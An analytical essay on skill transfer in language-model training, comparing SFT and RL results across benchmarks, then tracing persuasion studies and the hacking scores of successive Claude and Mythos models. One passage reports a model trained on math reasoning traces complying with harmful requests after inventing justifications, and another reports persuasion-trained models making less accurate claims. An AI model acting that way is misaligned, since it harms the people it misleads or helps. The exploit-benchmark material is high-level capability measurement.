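| Benchmarks | Without mathematics, code and reasoning | Without questions and instructions | Final mix |
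|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

With the final mix, the model came close to the best result in almost every row, so that run alone makes it look good at everything. The other two runs used the same amount of text but produced very different skill profiles. Without code in mid-training, the model could hardly fill gaps in code, despite its strong question answering.

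Smaller changes had similar effects. In a short run, compared with ordinary web text, data made from Reddit discussions raised scores on MMLU's exam questions from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered scores on school-level arithmetic from 22.4 to 21.2. In another, reasoning data raised arithmetic scores from 18.4 to 26.8 but lowered MMLU scores from 55.2 to 53.7. The team also searched for a better mix of web topics for pretraining. In 1-billion-parameter models, the mix they found improved the average score over 54 tasks but slightly lowered scores on 13 of them.

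A better data mix can also matter more than size. Olmo 3 7B scored 30.7 in code, compared with 20.5 for OLMo 2 32B, which has more than four times as many parameters, but the smaller model scored 9 points lower on the multiple-choice science questions. Olmo 3 kept most of OLMo 2's design, and its team put much more effort into code data.

The unbalanced runs do not isolate the effect of mathematics or code training on other skills. Each run had a fixed amount of text, so adding material on one subject meant removing material on another. The weaker question answering in the second run could come from the missing question-answering data, from harm by the extra mathematics and code, or from both. The comparison also leaves out the model's scores before mid-training, so a low score could mean that a skill declined or only improved less.

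## Experiments that train one skill and test the others

An experiment can test transfer directly by training a copy of a model on one skill and comparing it with the original on many other skills. The two have the same size, pretraining and developer, so the common causes that link skills across a leaderboard can't explain a difference between them. Unlike in the Olmo 3 data-mix runs, practice in one subject doesn't replace practice in another. If training on mathematics alone raises the copy's coding score by more than chance variation can explain, the mathematics training caused the rise.

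It may have done so only by changing how the model presents its answers, though. A base model can lose marks because it keeps writing after it has answered, or puts the answer where the grader doesn't check. Training that corrects these habits will raise scores in many subjects, even if the model is no better at any of them. Jin and colleagues had the same doubt when instruction training raised the mathematics scores of two Qwen models.

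### An audit of reasoning models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that had become good at mathematics had also improved at other tasks. They tested more than 20 openly available models on twelve benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, four covered other reasoning (coding, science, medicine and planning), and four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

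To compare the models, they defined a transferability index. For a group of benchmarks g, the relative gain is

Gain(g) = average over the benchmarks in g of (score after − score before) / score before

and the index is

TI(g) = 100 × Gain(g) / Gain(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the relative gain in the group was half the relative gain in mathematics. A negative index means that the model improved in mathematics but got worse, on average, at the other tasks.

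Huan and colleagues list the index for 15 models. It was positive for 14 of them on other reasoning tasks. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was negative for all nine models trained with SFT and positive for five of the six trained with RL.

However, all six RL models began as base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models began as versions that already followed instructions and so had more of that skill to lose. The two versions of a model called General-Reasoner avoid this problem because they started from the same base model. The model's index for the low-reasoning tasks was 38.9 with RL and −56.6 with SFT. But its training questions covered subjects such as chemistry and business as well as mathematics, so the pair is better evidence about the two methods than about transfer from mathematics.

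### One base model trained in two ways

Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the team kept only those with the correct final answer. One SFT version learned from solutions that included the larger model's long reasoning traces, and another learned from solutions without them. The RL version trained on the same problems and received a reward for each correct final answer.

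| Skill (benchmark) | Base model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
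| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT with traces and RL improved competition mathematics by similar amounts, but coding fell by 8 points under SFT with traces and rose by 11 under RL. So even for a single model, the effect of mathematics training on coding depends on the training method. Instruction following dropped by 27 points under SFT with traces and barely changed under RL.

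The individual scores are a better guide than the index. The SFT model without traces has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5, even though its coding got worse. Its index is high because the formula divides by its improvement in mathematics, which was small, and because its planning score rose 548% from a low start. The RL model's index also depends heavily on planning. Applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 (the paper reports 79.6), but about 15 without the planning benchmark.

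In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues published a close repeat of this test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen base model on nearly the same problems, along with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions. The table shows scores before and after RL on mathematics.

| Skill (benchmark) | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
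| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight after RL and Gemma on four. Gemma gained only 2 points on MATH500, so it had less improvement to transfer to other benchmarks. SFT again did more harm, lowering Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on all of them. Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 22.0 after SFT.

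The repeat confirms that RL on mathematics can help Qwen's coding and that SFT can damage a broad range of skills, but it does not confirm that RL protects instruction following. The results also depend heavily on procedure. The base model scored 10.7 on the planning test in the first study and 54.3 in the second, while the scores after RL were almost the same, 65.4 and 66.1. The gain shrank from 55 points to 12 because the untrained model did better under the second team's testing conditions. Training outcomes also varied despite similar data and settings, with RL raising the AIME 2024 score to 55.7 in one study and 33.1 in the other. That gap is larger than most of the transfer effects in either study.

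### Why reinforcement learning may disturb other skills less

The example answers used in SFT may look nothing like the model's own. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it mainly strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this keeps the model close to where it started, and that this closeness protects its other skills.

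They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the trained model gives it with probability q(y), the divergence is the sum over all answers of

p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each answer 50% of the time. A trained model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, while one that gives them 99% and 1% of the time has a divergence of 1.61. Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the original.

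Shenfeld and colleagues used either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and then tested older skills such as instruction following and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL versions kept almost all of their older skills, while the SFT versions lost much more. The divergence between each trained version's outputs and the original model's, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot.

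An experiment with a much smaller network suggests that forgetting depends more on how far training moves a network from its original predictions than on whether the method is SFT or RL. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. It then trained only on digits, with any even digit accepted as a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. SFT on arbitrarily chosen correct labels made the network forget more about clothing than RL did. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted, SFT caused less forgetting than RL.

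Huan and colleagues also found that RL moved their model less far from the base model than SFT did. On instruction-following questions, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without traces.

Staying close to the original explains how a model keeps a skill. It does not explain why coding improved after training on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues propose that RL changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their theory, the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics favours some strategies, and the preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. Let S be the strategies that training favours most for a new problem, V the strategies that work on it, and P₀ the original model's probabilities. In the simplest case, the chance of choosing a working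 strategy after training is

P₀(in both S and V) / P₀(in S)

For example, suppose a model uses exhaustive search on 20% of its attempts, algebra on 30% and recall from memory on 50%. Suppose mathematics training then eliminates recall and leaves the ratio of search to algebra unchanged. The model's chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 20% to 40% (0.2/0.5) on a problem that only search can solve, and falls from 50% to zero on one that only recall can solve. The same training therefore helps with one task and hurts another, as it did for Qwen's coding and tool use.

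Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts by having the base model and the RL model each answer 240 questions 16 times, then using another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the RL model. On one coding question, the base model used three approaches, while the RL model used one of those three, a binary search, all 16 times.

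However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might have used those strategies in a larger sample, or RL might have created them. The theory can't show which is true because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

Many attempts per problem can reveal changes in rare successes. In 1,024 attempts at each of 100 planning puzzles about moving coloured boxes, the Qwen base model solved 34 puzzles at least once, and the version trained on mathematics solved 51. On AIME 2024, the same training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but the number of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems only three times and the other only once, so chance could explain that loss.

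### Longer supervised training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that more SFT often reverses forgetting. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved, but the gains elsewhere were small and instruction following had declined, much as in the earlier study. When they continued for eight passes, several other skills dipped early in training, then recovered and finished above the base model's level.

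Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first copied the look of long reasoning and only later learned to use such reasoning.

They also varied the training material. The table compares the base model with four versions after eight passes. Countdown is a number game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target.

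| Benchmark | Base | Mathematics with traces | Countdown with traces | Mathematics, model's final solutions only | Mathematics, human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 82.4 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 52.8 |

Training on mathematics with traces raised coding scores by nearly 18 points. Training on human-written solutions to the same problems, which were short and often skipped steps, lowered them by 17. Countdown requires almost no knowledge beyond arithmetic, yet training on its traces improved coding and science, though it made instruction following slightly worse. The gains suggest that the model learned general habits from the traces, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. These habits can help in coding,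 science and mathematics, which fits Thomson's idea of overlapping processes better than the idea of one ability that raises everything.

Another of their comparisons gives the clearest evidence of transfer between coding and mathematics. Training on about 20,000 coding problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to 60.3, compared with 66.0 after training on mathematics. In the other direction, mathematics training raised the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 55.1, compared with 66.9 after coding training. Training on the other skill therefore produced about 89% of the gain from direct training in mathematics and about 60% in coding. However, a stronger model wrote the reasoning in both datasets, so much of what transferred may be that model's way of working.

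Transfer also depended on model size. With the same mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by only 2 points in coding, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics. If the trend continues, experiments on small models will underestimate transfer in the largest ones. But Ren and colleagues tested only a few sizes, all far smaller than leading commercial models.

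The same training made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After learning from mathematics traces, the 14-billion-parameter model complied after generating a justification, such as that the request was educational, in 67% of its responses. The rate was 6% for the base model and 31% after training on the same problems and final solutions without the traces. Nobody had trained the model on harmful requests, so a change in one area spread to another, though the change was in behaviour and not necessarily in ability.

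These results weaken the simple rule that gains from RL transfer to other skills while SFT causes forgetting. When Ren and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same questions and for the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results for general skills were mixed. The two runs did not use the same amount of compute, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better method either.

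### Transfer between other subjects

Mathematics is a convenient subject to train because a program can check the answers, but it may not be typical of other subjects. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built Reasoning Gym, a set of more than 100 generators of checkable problems, from algebra to board games. They used RL to train each copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category, then tested it on others.

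Thirteen of the 16 cross-category scores rose and three fell slightly. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised the score on a category of pattern and spatial tasks from 12% to 25%, but lowered the games score from 8.4% to 7.6%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points even though the model made little progress at the games, so the gain is hard to explain as skill at games carrying over to algebra.

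Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that transfer can be very uneven. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or other puzzles. The table shows test scores at the end of training, with approximate starting scores in the first row.

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
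| None | 40 | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Every kind of training raised the model's mathematics score by about 20 points, but only logic training made it good at logic. A researcher who tested only mathematics would therefore conclude that any training improves reasoning in general, while one who tested only logic would conclude that almost nothing transfers.

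The effect of training on a subject also depended on what the model had learned before. In a separate evaluation, a model trained only on science scored 38.3 in science. Training it on mathematics afterwards lowered the score to 25.4, but training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8. In another series, a model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8 in logic, compared with 88.1 after logic training alone. Mixing the three subjects in one run gave 95.4. Two releases could therefore have different skills after training on the same material in a different order.

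In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. They varied both the questions and the source of the reward. Some runs used a program that checked the final answer, and others used a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. All the runs below started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 questions. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length.

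| Questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Conversation training improved mathematics as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the conversation prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training improved conversation only about half as much as conversation training did (45% with the answer checker and 53% with the reward model). The three models have almost identical scores in mathematics and coding, but their conversation scores differ by more than 30 points.

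### Learning how to answer

Unrelated kinds of training sometimes produce nearly equal gains, possibly because they all teach the model to present its answers properly. Several results suggest that this explains much of the apparent transfer.

GPQA has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The base model that Yang and colleagues tested started near 10% and was still below 20% after mathematics training. It must have been failing to give usable answers to many questions, so the 9-point increase is weak evidence of better scientific reasoning. On MATH500, the same base model started at about 40% in Yang and colleagues' tests and at 71.6% in those of Yin and colleagues, which used different testing conditions. None of the four final mathematics scores in the table of training subjects reaches 71.6%.

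Coding scores can be just as misleading. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.9 on HumanEval before mathematics training, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5. After training, the larger model led by 87.2 to 82.9. Its low initial score probably did not mean that it was worse at coding. On another coding test, it often wrote the characters that stand for a line break instead of starting a new line. Correcting this in its answers, without any training, raised its score from 9.8 to 43.1.

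Scores also changed too quickly to reflect a newly learned skill. The smaller model's HumanEval score rose from 7.3 after one pass of mathematics training to 81.1 after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how fast each run learned the response format.

Better formatting explains only part of the improvement. When Yin and colleagues classified the errors on MATH500, only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning but a badly presented result. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after conversation training, almost as much as after mathematics training, which reduced them to 19.6%. On one of the box-moving puzzles used by Cheng and colleagues, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749 after mathematics training. Both answers in the pair they examined had the correct format, but only the trained model's plan delivered all three boxes.

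Losses can come from format too. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%, but in the study by Cheng and colleagues both models scored 0% after SFT, evidently because they had stopped giving answers that the grader could use. In one tool-use task, the Qwen model trained with RL made the correct request but failed because it then invented further steps. Other losses look real. The same model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines came first, although the base model had rejected it, and its answer was in the correct format.

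Models that already follow instructions have less to learn about format, and in the Llama family they also showed less transfer. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the HumanEval score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 2 points, compared with 24 for the Qwen base model. The Llama model also had less to transfer, because its mathematics improved by only 3 points. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the same Llama model and a similar Qwen model on their generated mathematics problems. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics benchmark, and the Llama model gained 1.1. Format alone is unlikely to explain that difference, since both models already followed instructions. Qwen may have learned more mathematics in pretraining, and almost any later training could bring it out.

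Most of these experiments used Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and at most a few hundred training steps. Commercial developers train much larger models for much longer, on many subjects at once. Ren and colleagues show that both model size and length of training can change a loss into a gain.

### Persuasion

None of these experiments measured persuasion or hacking. The main evidence on hacking comes from successive commercial models. A large experiment on persuasion compared the effect of making a model bigger with the effect of training it to persuade.

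In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's attitudes moved. With ten times as much training compute, a model shifted attitudes by about 1.6 percentage points more. Training aimed specifically at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions telling the model how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. (The first figure is in points on the attitude scale, and the other two are relative to the effect without the extra training or instructions.)

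In the most effective training method, the chatbot wrote several possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Larger models persuaded people somewhat better even without training for persuasion, which supports a modest version of the lineage claim. But training for persuasion could improve a model's persuasiveness more than using ten times the compute, so two models with the same general capability can differ considerably in how well they persuade. The study did not test whether training a model on coding or mathematics makes it more persuasive.

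Hackenburg and colleagues did find a trade-off within persuasion. They checked more than 466,000 factual claims from the conversations, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

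## Successive releases from a single developer

AI companies test their new models' hacking skills before release. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, documents that describe each model's abilities and risks. During 2026 it gave the same hacking tests to several successive Claude models, so outsiders can track the skill from one release to the next. For three of the models, Anthropic also commented on whether it had trained the skill.

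The models belong to two lines. Anthropic sells the Opus models to the general public and reserves the Mythos models, which are stronger at hacking, for selected organisations. It has not disclosed whether it trained any of these models from an earlier one's parameters, so neither line is known to be a lineage by descent.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To attack software, an attacker usually has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could misuse, and then develop an exploit, which is a working method of misusing it. Defenders need to be able to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, because they can't fix a flaw until they have found it.

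Three of Anthropic's tests cover these skills. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source programs. It has to find a flaw without hints about its location and then develop an exploit for it. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in an old version of the browser and makes 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 steps towards full control the model completes.

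The table combines results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran all these tests with its misuse safeguards switched off.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | OSS-Fuzz: flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | Firefox: working exploits | ExploitBench (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | – | 0 | 1.2% | 3.66 |
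| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 80% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.80 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.14 |

Within each line, nearly every score rose from one release to the next. The exception is OSS-Fuzz, where Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 roughly equal. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 on none. The scores go up and down if Anthropic's models are treated as one series ordered by release date. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was far worse at hacking, so the combined series shows a sharp drop that did not happen in either line.

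### The jump in Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to be so good at hacking. They called the skill "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Mythos Preview was a very large improvement over Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts at the Firefox task. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Outside testers also found improvement, though it varied by task. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported continued improvement in self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement in multi-step simulated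 attacks.

Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), compared the jump with the trend across companies. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

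Being ahead of the trend in hacking does not show why a model is ahead. The result would fit Anthropic's explanation if Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead in mathematics, law and everything else, but if it was ahead only in hacking, something more specific must have happened. The cyber index also mostly measures exploit development, so it gives little information about how much the model improved at finding flaws.

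A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained hacking directly with reinforcement learning. Hacking suits that method well, and Anthropic had already built many hacking tests to assess its models' safety. A developer can turn such tests into training exercises fairly easily. On this view, a larger base model would bring broad but modest gains, and a leap in one skill would be a sign of targeted training.

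Anthropic's statement contradicts the simplest version of this explanation, and the company knows what it trained the model to do. But "not explicitly trained" could describe a model that never saw a security exercise, or one that practised finding and repairing bugs but not exploiting them. In the second case, the skill would still have transferred from other training, but that training would have been closely related.

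Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and the April version was much stronger. Both are checkpoints of one model, so size is unlikely to explain the gap. Much of the skill apparently came from the later training, which could have been on security, or on code and long tasks that happened to help with security.

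The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. After Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so the partners may simply have searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them.

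### An attempt to hold hacking back

When Anthropic announced its next release, Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to reduce them separately from its other skills. If a single ability determined all of a model's skills, such efforts would either fail or make the model worse at other things too.

Hacking skill stayed about flat from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while coding skill improved. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 74% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. On a coding benchmark run by Cursor, a company that makes programming software, Opus 4.7 improved from 58% to 70%. Six weeks later, Opus 4.8 reached 78.8% on CyberGym.

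Successful suppression would produce this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence that Anthropic's efforts worked. The company did not publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts, so readers cannot tell whether hacking scores would have stayed flat anyway. Overall progress was also small by one measure. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page gives the model a general ECI of 157, compared with 156 for Anthropic's February model.

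### Opus 5 improved without security training

Opus 5 provides better evidence, because Anthropic said that it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any hacking skill the model had likely came from general improvement. Burnham's two worlds differ in what happens when a developer works on coding but not hacking, and Opus 5 is close to that case. In the contingent world, the model's hacking skill would have stalled.

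Hacking ability rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model found a flaw doubled from 38.5% to 79.4%. Working exploits in the Firefox test rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 out of 410. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a model can become much better at hacking without being deliberately trained to hack.

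The increase may overstate the improvement in skill. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the Firefox test, so the data may have included descriptions of them. CyScenarioBench avoids this problem by using newly written scenarios that have never been public. The rise there was smaller, from 24.4% to 33.7%. The smaller gain may also reflect a different skill, since this benchmark covers long operations with many stages, or chance, since Anthropic used only nine of its challenges.

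Opus 5 also learned partly from text written by other AI models, which Anthropic did not name. If a Mythos model wrote some of it, Opus 5 could have picked up habits that help with hacking even if none of the text was about security. Ren and colleagues' experiments showed how much a model can gain in one subject by imitating a stronger model's reasoning in another.

Coding and hacking are also closely related, so the result is not evidence that persuasion would improve too. Anthropic tested whether a version of Opus 5 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns autonomously, and found it well below the level needed. That test also requires a lot of independent planning, so a low result does not mean the model was bad at persuading people.

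### Why Opus 5 lagged in exploits

Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it completed only 4 exploits, compared with 13. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic described the model as comparable to Mythos 5 on many of the other tests and ahead on some. So two models with similar general ability and nearly equal skill at finding flaws differed a lot in the closely related skill of exploiting them.

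With only 17 exploits, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen about 5% of the time even if the two models were equally good at developing them. But the Firefox test shows the same gap with larger numbers, 131 working exploits against 221. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which it released later, also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox test and ExploitBench.

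Someone who believes in one general ability can reply that exploits are simply harder. A slightly weaker model might do as well as a stronger one on easy tasks and fall behind on hard ones. The formula behind the ECI allows a rough check of this idea. It implies that, on any one test,

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. When two models take the same test, D cancels out, and the gap between them is α times their difference in ability. For finding flaws, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is 0.04. For complete exploits, it is about 1.2. A single ability could produce both gaps only if the slope for exploits were about thirty times as steep, which is hard to believe.

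That calculation assumes a perfect model could find a flaw in every target. All the targets have known flaws, but some may be almost impossible to find within the limits of the test. Three models scored between 76.7% and 80%, which could mean they were all close to a practical ceiling. In that case, Mythos 5 might be much better at finding flaws than Opus 5, and the test would not show it.

The Firefox test gives partial credit for reaching an intermediate stage, so it shows where the models fall behind. Opus 5 reached at least this stage in 87.2% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 86.8% and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. The table shows how often attempts that reached this stage ended in a working exploit.

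| Model | Attempts with at least partial credit | Share of these that became working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 98% |

Anthropic took the Firefox results as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. However, the test supplies the crashes, so partial credit measures the early stages of exploit development, not the ability to find vulnerabilities. The difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models therefore lies mostly in the final stage of that process rather than in exploitation as a whole.

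On the contingent view, the natural explanation is that the Mythos models practised that final stage and Opus 5 did not, but this conflicts with what Carlini and colleagues wrote about Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's statements about both models are correct, neither had targeted training, yet Mythos Preview finished far more exploits than Opus 5, a newer model that had caught up with Mythos Preview's successor on many general tests. Something else would then have to explain the difference, such as a larger model or more practice at long programming tasks. That would be consistent with the idea that skills can improve a lot without targeted training, but it would also mean that general benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much each skill improves.

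The apparent size of the gap also depends on the test. For the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole networks and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models. In one simulation of a company network, the model succeeded in eight of ten attempts. The institute built these networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and without active defenders. A model may get through them by persistence and planning, with little need for the kind of exploit that Opus 5 struggled to finish.

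### Skills that got worse

Users and testers have reported several declines from one release to the next. At a public question session in January 2026, for example, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, released almost a year earlier. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "screwed that up". He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while concentrating on another.

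Altman's explanation fits the contingent world, though neglecting a skill would not normally make it worse. For the writing to decline, either the other training must have harmed it or GPT-5.2 must have started from a base model that wrote less well. A weaker base model is a serious possibility, because OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 its largest model at the time and has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.2. Altman hoped that later models in the GPT-5 series would write much better than GPT-4.5. Readers disagree more about good prose than about correct answers, so both the decline and any recovery are hard to measure.

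Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2, a test of long-context retrieval, or how well a model finds particular pieces of information hidden in a very long text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2% with texts of 256,000 tokens, and that it also fell with texts of a million tokens. The table compares this result with others that Mowshowitz collected for the two models.

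| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | 31 | 74 |
| Organic chemistry | 58 | 77 |
| Coding (CursorBench) | 58 | 70 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Research tasks (DRACO) | 76.5 | 77.7 |
| Recognising a shared theme | 80.6 | 72.8 |
| Retrieval from long texts (MRCR v2) | 91.9 | 59.2 |

Retrieval had risen just as abruptly one release earlier. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* that Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens, while the older, smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. A skill that rises and falls this much between neighbouring releases is not following general capability.

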